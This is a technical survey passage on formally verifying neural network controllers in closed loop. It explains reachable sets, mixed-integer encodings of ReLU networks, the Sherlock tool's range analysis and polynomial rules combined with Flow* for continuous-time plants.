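# Verifying neural network controllers in closed loop with linear and mixed-integer programs

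## Neural controllers, reachable sets and optimization problems

Closed-loop verification of a neural network controller means proving that a physical system under the network's control will behave acceptably from every starting state in a given set. The proof uses a mathematical model of the system and the network's weights. Researchers have tried such controllers in drone racing, autonomous driving and aircraft collision avoidance, where a rare failure can do serious damage. A common approach is to compute a set guaranteed to contain every state the system can reach, then check that it contains no unsafe state. Some methods compute this set by solving linear programs or mixed-integer linear programs, two standard types of optimization problem with mature solvers.

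### The plant and the loop

Control engineers call the physical system the *plant*. Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *OVERT*, take as their example a pendulum that a motor at the pivot tries to hold upright. Its state consists of two numbers, the angle θ and the angular velocity ω, and the control input is the motor's torque u. With gravity g, length ℓ and mass m, the plant is the differential equation

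d²θ/dt² = (g/ℓ) sin θ + u/(mℓ²).

In general, a plant has the form dx/dt = f(x, u), where x is a vector of n state variables. When a neural network computes u from x, the plant and network together form a *neural feedback loop*. Some papers call this a "neural network control system" or "neural feedback system".

*Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2022) assumes that the control input u changes only at discrete times, because neural controllers usually run on digital hardware. In *ReachNN* (2019), the network reads the state at times 0, δ, 2δ and so on, and the plant receives the resulting output as a constant input until the next reading. This is called sample and hold, or zero-order hold. It simplifies the analysis considerably, because u is an unknown constant within each interval. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning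 with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) treats u as an additional state variable with derivative zero.

Many methods drop the differential equation and start from a step-by-step update rule, xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ) with uₜ = c(xₜ), where c is the network. For the pendulum and a time step Δτ, the simplest discretization gives

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + Δτ ωₜ

ωₜ₊₁ = ωₜ + Δτ ((g/ℓ) sin θₜ + uₜ/(mℓ²)).

Sidrane and colleagues insist that the discretized system is different from the original. A proof about the update rule does not apply to the differential equation unless someone also bounds the discretization error.

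### ReLU networks, and a loop small enough to solve by hand

A feedforward network with k hidden layers computes its output in k + 1 stages:

z₀ = x

zᵢ = σ(Wᵢ zᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ) for i = 1, …, k

u = Wₖ₊₁ zₖ + bₖ₊₁

Training fixes the weight matrices Wᵢ and the bias vectors bᵢ. The activation function σ acts on each entry of a vector separately. In a ReLU network, σ is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero.

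If the sign of every ReLU's input is fixed, each max disappears from the formulas and u is an affine function of x (a linear function plus a constant). The network is therefore a continuous, piecewise affine function. With N ReLUs there are up to 2ᴺ sign patterns, although many of them may not occur for any input. Over a limited set of network inputs, some ReLUs receive values of only one sign, and these cause no difficulty. A ReLU whose input can take either sign over the set is called *unstable*.

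Take a plant with a single state variable, x' = x + u, where x' stands for the next state and not for a derivative. The controller is

u = −0.5 ReLU(x) + 0.5 ReLU(−x),

a network with one hidden layer of two neurons and no biases. The loop may start anywhere in [−1, 1], so both ReLUs are unstable. If x ≥ 0, the second term vanishes and u = −0.5x. If x < 0, the first term vanishes, ReLU(−x) equals −x, and u is again −0.5x. Hence x' = 0.5x for every starting state, and the true set of next states is [−0.5, 0.5]. The kinks of the two ReLUs cancel. A method that bounds each ReLU separately can miss the cancellation, which makes this loop a handy test of how much a method gives away.

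### Reachable sets and what they can prove

The *reachable set* at time t contains all states the loop can be in at that time. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) defines it recursively for discrete time. R₀ is the initial set, and Rₜ₊₁ is the set of all states the loop can reach in one step from a state in Rₜ. In the scalar loop, the sets are [−1, 1], [−0.5, 0.5], [−0.25, 0.25] and so on. Many definitions add a bounded disturbance to the plant, so each state has a set of possible successors.

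A safety property requires the loop to avoid certain states at every step up to some horizon T, so no reachable set Rₜ with t ≤ T may contain an unsafe state. For the pendulum, Sidrane and colleagues require the angle to stay above −0.2167 radians for 25 steps of 0.1 seconds. A goal-reaching property requires the loop to enter a goal set by time T. In another benchmark from Sidrane and colleagues, a car must enter a small rectangle around the origin in 10 steps. The property holds if all of Rₜ lies inside the goal for some t ≤ T. This condition is slightly stronger than necessary, because two trajectories can both reach the goal without ever being in it at the same time. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) allows each initial state to reach the goal at a different time.

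A finite horizon is less limiting than it might appear. Chen and Sankaranarayanan point out in *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems* that failures often show up within a known time if they occur at all, and that a model with uncertain, drifting parameters may not stay valid indefinitely.

Methods usually compute an *overapproximation* of Rₜ, a set that contains Rₜ, rather than Rₜ itself. If the larger set avoids the unsafe states, so does Rₜ, and if the larger set fits inside the goal, so does Rₜ. But Rₜ can meet either condition even when the larger set does not. For example, if a method returns [−0.6, 0.6] for the next states of the scalar loop, it proves that x' stays below 0.7 but not that x' stays below 0.55, although both are true. In the terminology of *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020), such a method is *sound*, because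 a property holds whenever the method reports that it holds, but not *complete*, because the method fails to prove some true properties.

### Why simulation does not settle the matter

Simulating the loop from many starting states takes far less computation, and industry relies on it. But an initial set such as [−1, 1] contains infinitely many states, and any finite number of runs leaves almost all of them unexamined. This matters because failures can be spread very unevenly. Chen and Sankaranarayanan describe a system with three state variables and four modes of operation in which only 6 of 5,000 random trajectories reached one particular mode. If that mode were the dangerous one, a tester who ran 300 simulations would have about a 70 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong. They also report more realistic systems in which nearly 100 million random simulations missed a violation that a more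 exhaustive search found quite easily.

Mitra, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2013) describe a failure of Alice, a self-driving van that a Caltech team entered in the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge. Alice had completed hours of simulation and more than 300 miles of autonomous test-driving. One module braked the van whenever it strayed too far from its planned path, and another limited the steering rate at low speed to protect the steering system. During a sharp left turn into traffic, the van strayed, braked, and could then no longer steer sharply enough to follow the path. The planner responded with an even sharper turn, and the cycle repeated in the middle of a busy intersection. The organizers disqualified the van. The team had tested each component on its own, but Mitra and colleagues trace the fault to the interaction of the components with one another and with the vehicle. A neural controller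 raises the same concern, because a proof about the network's outputs alone does not verify the closed loop.

### Why no algorithm computes the exact answer in general

No algorithm can correctly decide, for every closed loop and every set of unsafe states, whether the loop can reach an unsafe state. Chen and Sankaranarayanan recall that the problem is undecidable for nonlinear plants, even those that don't switch between modes. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) proves that it is also undecidable for neural controllers, even when the plant's next state is just the network's output.

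Their proof uses the loop to simulate a two-counter machine, a program whose lines can add one to a counter, subtract one from it, or jump to another line if the counter is zero. No algorithm can decide for every such program whether it halts. Schilling and Zimmermann store the current line number and the two counters as three state variables. They then build a ReLU network with six hidden layers and integer weights that maps each configuration of the machine to the next, so each turn of the loop executes one line. The target set consists of the states whose line number is that of the STOP instruction. The loop reaches this set if and only if the program halts, so an algorithm for reachability would also solve the halting problem. The proof needs only a single starting state.

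The argument requires an unlimited number of steps. For a fixed number, one can compute the reachable sets step by step if the plant is piecewise linear, like a ReLU network, because such functions map a polyhedron (a set described by finitely many linear inequalities) to a finite union of polyhedra. If the plant contains a sine or an exponential, the sets are no longer unions of polyhedra, and this method no longer applies.

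Gao, Kong and colleagues (2014), in *Delta-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems*, note that reachability is undecidable for simple classes of plants that switch between differential equations, even when both the time and the number of switches are bounded. They therefore allow errors in one direction. For a chosen tolerance δ > 0, their procedure answers either "safe" or that some perturbation of size at most δ would make the system unsafe. This weaker question is decidable for a wide range of nonlinear systems. A "safe" answer is always correct, but a system that is only narrowly safe may not receive it. Similarly, overapproximation can prove safety correctly but may fail to do so for some safe systems.

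### Linear programs, integer variables and boxes

A linear program asks for the largest or smallest value of a linear expression under linear constraints. Take two variables with the constraints

y ≥ 0, y ≤ x, x + y ≤ 3.

The points that satisfy all three constraints form a triangle with corners (0, 0), (3, 0) and (1.5, 1.5). Minimizing and maximizing x and y over this triangle takes four linear programs, which give the box 0 ≤ x ≤ 3, 0 ≤ y ≤ 1.5. This is the smallest box that contains the triangle, but it has twice the triangle's area and includes points such as (0, 1.5) that violate the constraints.

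For n state variables the same procedure takes 2n programs, and Sidrane and colleagues use it to obtain their reachable sets. The box does not preserve the relation y ≤ x, and a method that restarts from a new box at every step can accumulate such losses over time. Optimizing other linear expressions gives other shapes. For instance, the maximum of x + y defines a slanted face that cuts off a corner of the box. Everett and colleagues allow any list of such expressions.

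Now require in addition that y be an integer. The triangle shrinks to two horizontal segments, one at y = 0 with x between 0 and 3, the other at y = 1 with x between 1 and 2, and the maximum of y falls from 1.5 to 1. This is a mixed-integer linear program. Dutta, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks*, write the general form as

maximize a·x + b·w subject to Ax + Bw ≤ c,

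with real variables x and integer variables w; without w it is a linear program. Variables restricted to 0 or 1 can express a choice between two cases, which is how a mixed-integer program represents an unstable ReLU without error. The price is solving time. Solvers handle linear programs efficiently, whereas mixed-integer programs are NP-hard, and the best known algorithms take exponential time in the worst case.

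Dropping the requirement that y be an integer is an example of a *relaxation*. It keeps every point that was allowed and adds others, so the maximum cannot fall. A relaxed bound may be too loose to prove a property, but it never excludes a state that the system can reach.

### One step of the loop as an optimization problem

With these pieces, the next set of the scalar loop becomes the answer to two optimization problems. The upper end is the solution of

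maximize x' subject to

- x' = x + u
- u = −0.5p + 0.5q
- p = max(x, 0)
- q = max(−x, 0)
- −1 ≤ x ≤ 1

and the lower end comes from minimizing x' under the same constraints. The exact answers are 0.5 and −0.5. Everything here is linear except the two lines with a max. A method can keep those lines exact by giving each a 0/1 variable, or it can replace them with linear inequalities that hold for every x in [−1, 1] and solve an ordinary linear program. The pendulum adds the term sin θ, which no finite set of linear constraints and 0/1 variables reproduces exactly over an interval of angles. There a method has to enclose the sine between simpler functions, or leave the plant to a different kind of tool.

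Everett and colleagues judge the exact one-step problem intractable in practice, so they relax the network. Sidrane and colleagues keep the ReLUs exact and relax the plant. Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues (2025) observe in *Polyhedral Enclosures* that methods that use abstractions to propagate a set through the plant and the network are faster but less precise than methods that encode the loop as a combinatorial problem. For each method, we can ask which linear or mixed-integer program bounds the states one step after a given set, and what its designers relaxed to write that program.

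## Sherlock's exact bounds on a controller's output

Dutta and colleagues introduced Sherlock, a tool for bounding the output of a ReLU network, in their 2017 preprint. Dutta, Jha and colleagues presented a fuller version in *Output Range Analysis for Deep Feedforward Neural Networks* at the NASA Formal Methods symposium in 2018. Sherlock analyzes the network without relaxation but does not model the plant. It takes a network u = c(x) with one output, a bounded polyhedron P of network inputs and a tolerance δ > 0. It returns an interval that contains c(x) for every x in P and extends at most δ beyond the true minimum and maximum. A network with several outputs needs one run per output.

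Bounds on a controller's output can be useful even without a model of the plant. For instance, they can be used to prove that a controller never commands a throttle setting beyond a car's rated limits. In the preprint, Dutta and colleagues analyzed a controller with three inputs and two hidden layers of 300 and 200 neurons. They showed that its output stays between −2.68772 and 3.00263 for all states in the box [−0.5, 0.5]³.

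### One ReLU, one binary variable

Let s be the input of a ReLU and z its output, so that z = max(s, 0). Suppose we know bounds L ≤ s ≤ U with L < 0 < U, which means that the ReLU is unstable. Introduce a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and require

- z ≥ 0
- z ≥ s
- z ≤ s − L(1 − a)
- z ≤ Ua

If a = 1, the third line becomes z ≤ s. Together with the second it forces z = s, and the first then requires s ≥ 0. The fourth line becomes z ≤ U, which already holds. If a = 0, the fourth line becomes z ≤ 0, so z = 0, and the second line requires s ≤ 0. The third becomes 0 ≤ s − L, which always holds. The two values of a therefore reproduce the two pieces of the ReLU exactly. A stable ReLU needs no binary variable, because z = s if L ≥ 0 and z = 0 if U ≤ 0.

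This version, with separate lower and upper bounds, follows *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017). Sherlock uses a single large constant M in place of both −L and U. M must be at least as large as the absolute value of any ReLU's input. A smaller M would exclude some inputs in P, so the computed maximum could be too low.

Dutta and colleagues describe this "big-M" encoding as a standard trick in optimization. Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess (2017) had already used it in *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks* to measure how much disturbance a classifier tolerates before its answer changes. Lomuscio and Maganti (2017) gave essentially the same four inequalities in *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*. They proved that a network can produce an output in a given set if and only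 if the resulting program has a solution.

Lomuscio and Maganti also tried the encoding on a controller. Their network has three hidden layers of 16 neurons and balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. They considered all states in which the pole leans four to five degrees to the right, the cart is near the middle of its track and both are moving slowly. They proved that in every such state, the network scores a push to the right at least 100 points above a push to the left. The proof covers only single decisions, so it does not show that the pole stays up.

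### The whole network, and what loose bounds cost

The encoding of a network with k hidden layers contains the linear equation sᵢ = Wᵢzᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ for each hidden layer and the four inequalities for each of its neurons. It also contains the inequalities that define P, with z₀ = x, and the output equation u = Wₖ₊₁zₖ + bₖ₊₁. Every x in P extends to a solution, and every solution has x in P and u = c(x). Maximizing u under these constraints therefore gives the exact maximum of c over P.

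The encoding needs bounds for every neuron. Dutta and colleagues obtain them by interval arithmetic, which passes a box through the network layer by layer. To find the largest possible value of a weighted sum, it uses the upper bound of each input with a positive weight and the lower bound of each input with a negative weight. This is exact for the first layer if P is a box, but in later layers it ignores the dependencies between neurons. In the scalar loop's controller, p = ReLU(x) and q = ReLU(−x) both range over [0, 1], so interval arithmetic bounds p + q by 2, even though p + q equals |x| and never exceeds 1. Plate, Hahn and colleagues (2025) note in *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* that the bounds typically grow exponentially with depth.

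Loose bounds slow the solver down but do not make the answer wrong. MILP solvers such as Gurobi first solve the relaxation in which each a can take any value between 0 and 1. If some a comes out fractional, the solver can either add an inequality that removes the fractional solution but no integer solution, or split the problem into a case with a = 0 and a case with a = 1. It repeats this, discarding a case once its relaxed maximum is no higher than the output at an input the solver has already found.

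How many cases it can discard depends on L and U. With a fractional a, the two upper limits on z cross at a = (s − L)/(U − L), so z can be as large as

U(s − L)/(U − L).

This is the straight line from the point (L, 0) to the point (U, U). The wider the bounds, the further the line lies above the ReLU. For the scalar loop's controller, u = −0.5p + 0.5q, the tight bounds L = −1 and U = 1 give a relaxed maximum of 0.5, which is exact. With M = 10 instead, the relaxation allows q = 5.5 at x = −1, so the relaxed maximum rises to 2.75 and the solver has to branch to lower it to 0.5.

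Tjeng and colleagues measured the effect on an image classifier by computing neuron bounds either for the small set of perturbed images they wanted to check or for all possible images. The average solving time was 0.08 seconds with the first set of bounds and 56 seconds with the second, and the average number of cases rose from about 2 to 650. The final section on solver time covers tighter bounds and stronger encodings further.

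### Alternating local and global search

One could give the whole program to a solver and wait. Dutta and colleagues found this expensive, and they observed that a general solver makes no use of the network's gradient, which costs little more to compute than its value. Climbing along the gradient quickly leads to inputs with high outputs, and these let the solver discard more cases. Climbing alone can get stuck at a local maximum, so Sherlock alternates between the two:

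1. Choose a starting point x in P and compute c(x).
2. Note which ReLUs are on at x. All inputs with the same pattern form a polyhedron, on which c is affine. Maximize c over the part of this polyhedron inside P, which takes one linear program.
3. The solution usually lies on the edge of the polyhedron. Move it by a small random amount, so that it may enter a neighbouring polyhedron, and repeat step 2. Stop when the gains or the steps become too small, or after a preset number of rounds. Call the best output so far v.
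4. Add the constraint u ≥ v + δ to the mixed-integer program and ask the solver for any solution at all.
5. If there is one, return to step 2 from that input. If there is none, report v + δ as the upper bound.

In step 4 the solver can stop at the first input that is better by δ, even if that input is far from the best. Only the last query, which is infeasible, has to rule out all the remaining cases. Gurobi can also keep its search tree between queries instead of starting over.

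The algorithm always terminates. Since c is continuous and P is closed and bounded, c has a maximum v* on P. Each return to step 2 raises the value by at least δ, so if the starting value is v₀, there can be at most (v* − v₀)/δ returns. When the last query is infeasible, no input in P has an output of v + δ or more, so v* < v + δ. Also, v is the output at an input in P, so v ≤ v*. The reported bound is therefore valid and exceeds the true maximum by at most δ.

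For the scalar loop's controller on [−1, 1], take δ = 0.05 and start at x = 0.4, where u = −0.2. Here p is on and q is off, so the polyhedron is the interval [0, 1], and the linear program moves to x = 0, where u = 0. Suppose the random move then goes right. The next linear program returns to 0, and the local search stops with v = 0. The solver then looks for an input with u ≥ 0.05 and might return x = −0.2, where u = 0.1. There q is on and p is off, and the linear program over [−1, 0] moves to x = −1, where u = 0.5. The next query, for u ≥ 0.55, has no solution.

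Sherlock would report 0.55 as the upper bound and, by symmetry, −0.55 as the lower bound. The true range is [−0.5, 0.5], and the local search has found both endpoints, at x = 1 and x = −1. With δ = 0.001, the reported range shrinks to [−0.501, 0.501].

Because of the tolerance, Sherlock can fail to prove a true property. With δ = 0.05, it would not confirm that u stays below 0.52. Liu and colleagues therefore list it as sound but not complete, whereas they list solvers that use the same encoding to answer a direct yes-or-no query as complete.

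The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, but solvers use floating-point numbers. Lomuscio and Maganti warn that rounding could make a reachable output look unreachable. They therefore allow small discrepancies between the layers, totaling at most 10⁻⁶ in most of their experiments.

### Experiments against Reluplex and a plain MILP

Dutta and colleagues compared Sherlock with Reluplex, a solver that Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017. Reluplex extends the simplex algorithm for linear programs with special rules for ReLUs. It decides whether a network can produce an output in a given interval but does not compute ranges, so for the preprint, Dutta and colleagues called Reluplex repeatedly on smaller and smaller intervals until they knew the range to within 0.01. Sherlock's tolerance was 0.001.

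The first experiment ran Sherlock and Reluplex on random networks, 100 of each kind, with a limit of 20 minutes per network. With two inputs, two hidden layers of 10 neurons and about half of the weights nonzero, Sherlock solved all 100 in an average of 0.47 seconds, and Reluplex solved 66. With five inputs and eight layers of 10 neurons, Sherlock solved 64 and Reluplex solved 12, including 8 that Sherlock had failed to solve. Neither tool solved any network with 10 inputs and five layers of 50 neurons when half of the weights were nonzero. When only 5 percent were nonzero, Sherlock solved 99 and Reluplex solved 32, so the number of neurons alone is a poor guide to difficulty.

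They also trained six networks to imitate known functions of two variables. On the network with a single layer of 200 neurons, Sherlock took 2.4 seconds and Reluplex took almost 14 minutes. On the four larger networks, with 500 to 1,500 neurons, Reluplex reached its one-hour time limit, while Sherlock needed between 8 seconds and 10 minutes.

The 2018 experiments add a plain MILP, in which Gurobi maximizes the output without local search. They cover 16 networks, with δ = 0.05. Four imitate known functions, and twelve come from unrolling closed loops, which is why some have so many layers. Reluplex's task was easier this time because it only had to confirm the range Sherlock found. The table shows the processor time for seven networks, with Sherlock and the plain MILP each running on one core.

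| Neurons | Layers | Sherlock | Plain MILP | Reluplex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 2 s | 2.9 s | 16 min |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 min 20 s | 36 s | 1 h 6 min |
| 731 | 7 | 3.9 s | 3.1 s | 1 h 35 min |
| 2,292 | 14 | 8 min 11 s | 1 h 1 min | internal error |
| 3,057 | 19 | 1 h 7 min | 15 h 1 min | internal error |
| 3,822 | 24 | 5 h 57 min | timeout | internal error |
| 6,845 | 127 | 3 min 27 s | timeout | internal error |

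Local search helps mainly on large networks. On one core, Sherlock was faster than the plain MILP on all six networks with more than 1,000 neurons, but slower on eight of the ten smaller ones, usually by about a second. The largest network was among the easier ones because the first local search happened to reach the global maximum and the linear relaxation was tight enough to confirm it without branching.

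The comparison with Reluplex is harder to interpret because ten of Reluplex's 16 runs ended in an internal error, which reflects the early state of the prototype more than its method. Tjeng and colleagues provide separate evidence in favour of mixed-integer programming. Their program was two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest change to an image that alters a classifier's answer.

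All the reported experiments use ReLU networks. Dutta and colleagues also explain how to encode functions such as tanh by replacing the curve with straight pieces and adding an error interval to each. The result is then an overapproximation whose accuracy depends on the pieces as well as on δ.

### Searching without a certificate

*A Simple Algorithm for Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks* (Rojas, Espinoza and colleagues, 2026) drops the computationally demanding mixed-integer program and searches with simulated annealing. To minimize a network's output over a box, the algorithm proposes random moves from the current input and reflects any move that would leave the box. It always accepts an improvement and sometimes accepts a worse point, with a probability that falls as a temperature parameter decreases. It returns the lowest output it has found. The algorithm needs only the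 network's outputs, so it works for any architecture.

That lowest output comes from an actual input, so the true minimum is at most this value. It may be lower, which would make the reported range too narrow. For a safety proof, any error must make the range too wide instead. Rojas and colleagues prove that the search converges to the minimum in probability as the number of steps goes to infinity, but they give no rate for a finite run. They also acknowledge that the classical guarantees for simulated annealing assume a logarithmic cooling schedule, which is much slower than the geometric one they use.

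Their experiments do not settle the matter either. They trained networks to imitate functions with known minima and checked whether the search found those minima, but a network's minimum can differ from that of the function it imitates. In one example, the search reported the imitated function's minimum of 0 even though the network's average error was about 1.

Estimates of this kind can refute a claimed bound, because a single input that exceeds it is enough. They could also supply starting points for Sherlock. Proving a bound without solving a large mixed-integer program requires a method that may overestimate the output range but never underestimates it. For example, *Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks* (Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal, 2019) proposes replacing the network with a smaller one whose weights are intervals and whose output range contains the original range.

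### Closing the loop with a learned plant

A controller's exact output range does not by itself give tight reachable sets. In the scalar loop, x lies in [−1, 1] and u in [−0.5, 0.5]. From these ranges alone, we can conclude only that x' = x + u lies in [−1.5, 1.5]. This interval is three times as wide as the true set, and wider than the initial set even though the loop contracts. The ranges alone don't show that u is negative when x is positive. The one-step program for this loop avoids the problem by including the plant's equation and maximizing x' instead of u.

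This works because the plant is linear. *Learning and Verification of Feedback Control Systems using Feedforward Neural Networks*, which Dutta, Jha and colleagues presented at the 2018 conference on Analysis and Design of Hybrid Systems, gives a different solution for nonlinear plants. They simulated the plant's differential equation and trained a ReLU network on the results to predict the next state from the current state and the control input. The controller is a second ReLU network, which they trained by running the loop forward for several steps and penalizing states far from the target. Connecting the two gives a single, deeper ReLU network that maps the current state to the next one, and Sherlock can bound its outputs.

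The exact set of next states can be a union of exponentially many polyhedra, so Dutta and colleagues enclose it in one polyhedron. They fix a list of linear expressions in the state variables, called a template, and use Sherlock to find the smallest and largest value of each. The resulting polyhedron becomes the initial set for the next step. Later papers call this a *concrete step*.

After i such steps, the bounds can be more than iε away from the best possible ones, where ε is Sherlock's tolerance, because each step restarts from an enclosing polyhedron that may contain unreachable states. Dutta and colleagues state that the difference is at most iε. For a counterexample, suppose a plant rotates the plane by 45 degrees at every step and starts from the square with |x₁| ≤ 1 and |x₂| ≤ 1. After two steps the true reachable set is the same square, but boxes computed one step at a time extend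 to ±1.41 after the first step and ±2 after the second, even if ε = 0. These boxes are still valid overapproximations.

The alternative in the same paper avoids the intermediate polyhedra by putting k copies of the plant and the controller into one program and bounding only the state after k steps. These were later called *symbolic steps*. The bounds are within ε of the true ones for that step, but the program has to encode k times as many neurons.

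Dutta and colleagues used these tools to check two properties. The first is that every trajectory enters a target set around the origin. To check this, they compute the next reachable set, remove the part inside the target, and repeat from the remainder until nothing is left. The second, region stability, requires the loop to enter the target and stay there forever. To check this, they look for a reachable set inside the target that the loop maps back into itself after l steps. The same argument then applies to every later block of l steps, so a finite computation covers unlimited time. If l is greater than 1, however, this test covers only every l-th step, and the steps in between need a separate check.

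They report times for seven benchmarks with two to four state variables, on a server with 24 cores. The smallest benchmark took 7.5 seconds for the reachable sets and 2.8 seconds for stability. One with three state variables took 63 minutes for the reachable sets, with five steps in each program, and 112 minutes for stability, with 16 steps. Another with three state variables and slightly larger networks took 48 seconds for the reachable sets, with one step, and 18 seconds for stability, with three steps. This suggests that long symbolic computations can be very slow, although the comparison is not controlled because the plants differ.

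All these proofs are about the learned plant, a network trained on simulated data. Training makes the network fit that data closely but doesn't bound its error at other states, so a trajectory of the differential equation could leave a set that the network's trajectories never leave. Extending a proof to the differential equation would require a guaranteed bound on the difference between the two models over the whole region, added to the learned model as a disturbance at every step. The learned model also gives the state only at discrete times, so a trajectory could pass through an unsafe region between two of them. Proofs about a learned model may be the best one can do if the only available model of a system is a network fitted to measurements, as Dutta and colleagues assume in their problem statement, but the differential equations were available for their benchmarks.

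Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan (2019), in *Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems using Regressive Polynomial Rule Inference*, returned to the differential equations. Simply alternating Sherlock with Flow*, a tool that encloses the solutions of such equations, failed after two control steps on their motivating example, so they needed to know more about the controller than its output range.

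## Sherlock with polynomial regression for continuous-time plants

The motivating example of the 2019 paper is TORA, a standard test problem in nonlinear control. A cart on a spring carries a rotating mass, and a motor turns the mass to calm the cart's oscillation. If x₁ and x₂ are the position and velocity of the cart, and x₃ and x₄ the angle and angular velocity of the mass, the plant is

dx₁/dt = x₂

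dx₂/dt = −x₁ + 0.1 sin x₃

dx₃/dt = x₄

dx₄/dt = u.

The controller is a ReLU network with three hidden layers and 300 neurons in total. It reads the state once per time unit and holds u constant between readings. Dutta and colleagues started the loop from a box only 0.01 wide in each variable and wanted to enclose its behaviour for 20 control steps.

Two existing tools can be combined for this. Flow* encloses the solutions of a differential equation in a *flowpipe*, a chain of sets that each cover a short time interval, and Sherlock bounds the controller's output. At the start of each control step, Sherlock computes the smallest and largest u over the current box. Flow* then treats u as an unknown constant in that interval and computes the flowpipe up to the next reading. Every part of this procedure is sound, but after two control steps the sets had grown so large that Flow* could not continue.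 The same combination also failed on all ten benchmarks in the paper's tables.

### The wrapping effect

In the scalar loop, the controller computes u = −0.5x, but the ranges of x and u alone put the next state only in [−1.5, 1.5], as the previous section showed. For x in [−1.5, 1.5], the exact range of u is [−0.75, 0.75], and the next interval is [−2.25, 2.25]. The computed interval grows by half at every step while the true set shrinks by half, so after ten steps the computed bounds are about ±58 and the true ones about ±0.001.

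Sherlock's ranges are exact here, so they do not cause the loose bound. The pairs (x, u) that occur form a line segment from (−1, 0.5) to (1, −0.5). Two separate ranges enclose this segment in a rectangle, which also contains the point (1, 0.5), where x is at its maximum and u increases it further. The controller never produces this pair, but the computed bound of 1.5 comes from it.

This is an instance of the *wrapping effect*, the growth of error from enclosing each set in a simple shape that does not preserve how the variables depend on one another. The rectangle here loses the relation between the state and the control input, just as the boxes in the earlier rotating square example lost the relation between two state variables.

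A better range analysis would not help much, and a later experiment supports this. In *POLAR-Express*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) paired Flow* with α,β-CROWN, a newer and faster tool for bounding a network's outputs. The pairing proved none of the 26 closed-loop properties that their own tool, also called POLAR-Express, proved. On TORA, with four controllers different from the one above, the pairing ran for two to four and a half minutes each time without a result, whereas POLAR-Express needed less than a second. Part of the pairing's running time comes from the wrapping effect, because Flow* slows down as the sets grow.

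The same experiment shows that analysing the plant and the controller with separate methods can work. CORA and JuliaReach, which Wang and colleagues count among the range-based tools, both proved all four TORA properties. They use zonotopes and related sets, in which several variables can share a parameter and so remain linked. This suggests that the plain interval for u is the main problem.

### A polynomial rule for the controller

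Dutta and colleagues solve the problem by giving Flow* a description of u that still contains x. Let D be a box around the current reachable set, and let c be the function that the network computes. They look for a polynomial p and an interval I such that

c(x) ∈ p(x) + I for every x in D.

A polynomial together with an error interval is a *Taylor model*, and Dutta and colleagues call this particular one a polynomial rule for the network. Flow* already stores its sets as Taylor models, so the rule fits into its computations directly. Each control step then has four parts:

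1. Take the Taylor model X of the reachable set at the time of the reading.
2. Compute a rule p + I that holds for every state in X.
3. Substitute X into the rule, which gives a Taylor model for u.
4. Run Flow* on the differential equation with this u until the next reading.

For the scalar loop, p(x) = −0.5x and I = [0, 0], so x' = x − 0.5x. Taylor models add their polynomials symbolically, so the two terms combine to 0.5x. The next set is [−0.5, 0.5], which is exact.

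This method keeps the plant's original differential equation, whereas the 2018 work used a learned plant model. Its flowpipes cover all times between readings, and it allows disturbances that vary over time.

Ordinary Taylor model arithmetic can overestimate how the error from the interval I accumulates. Suppose the rule for the scalar loop were u ∈ −0.5x + [−0.01, 0.01]. After one step the state is 0.5x₀ + r, where x₀ is the initial state and r is an unknown number in [−0.01, 0.01]. The second step halves the whole state, including r, so the old error should shrink to 0.5r. But ordinary Taylor model arithmetic treats the error intervals as independent. It adds the interval for r to the interval for −0.5r, so the old error grows to ±0.015 instead of shrinking to ±0.005. Each step also adds a new error of ±0.01. After ten steps the total is about ±1.13, larger than the initial set.

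The error interval starts much smaller than the boxes did but grows at the same rate. If the software instead keeps each error as a symbol and records the linear map that has acted on it since, the total error never reaches ±0.02. Flow* has such an option for the differential equation, called symbolic remainders, which Dutta and colleagues used in all their tests. *POLAR* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2021) later applied the same idea to the layers of the network.

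### Fitting the polynomial

To find p, Dutta and colleagues sample states from D, evaluate the network at each and fit a polynomial to the outputs. Ordinary least squares chooses the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared errors. This problem is linear because p is linear in its coefficients, though not in x. But in practice, ordinary least squares often gave large coefficients, which make the later error analysis computationally intensive.

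They counter this in two ways. The first is ridge regression, which minimizes

Σᵢ (c(xᵢ) − p(xᵢ))² + γ Σⱼ aⱼ²,

where the xᵢ are the samples, the aⱼ are the coefficients of p, and the constant γ sets the penalty for large coefficients. The second is to fit in stages. They fit an affine function first, then fit a purely quadratic polynomial to whatever error remains, and continue to higher degrees until the largest error at the samples is within a tolerance. Most of the fit therefore ends up in the terms of low degree.

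The samples do not affect soundness. If they miss a region where the network behaves differently, p will fit badly there, and the error analysis will return a wider interval I, which may cause the proof to fail.

### Replacing the polynomial by linear pieces

The interval I must contain c(x) − p(x) for every x in D, not just for the samples. Finding the largest and smallest difference directly is a mixed-integer *nonlinear* program, because a ReLU network needs binary variables and p contains products of variables. Dutta and colleagues judge such programs far too large for current solvers, even for tiny networks. They therefore replace p with a piecewise-linear function g that stays within a tolerance ε of it, so that comparing g with the network is a MILP.

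To build g, their algorithm covers D with boxes one at a time:

1. Pick a point s in the part of D that no box covers yet, and take the tangent to p at s, which is an affine function.
2. Place a small box of width h around s, and check that p and the tangent differ by at most ε everywhere in the box.
3. Try to extend the box by h in each direction in turn. Keep an extension if the box stays inside the uncovered part and the difference stays within ε. Otherwise, stop extending in that direction.
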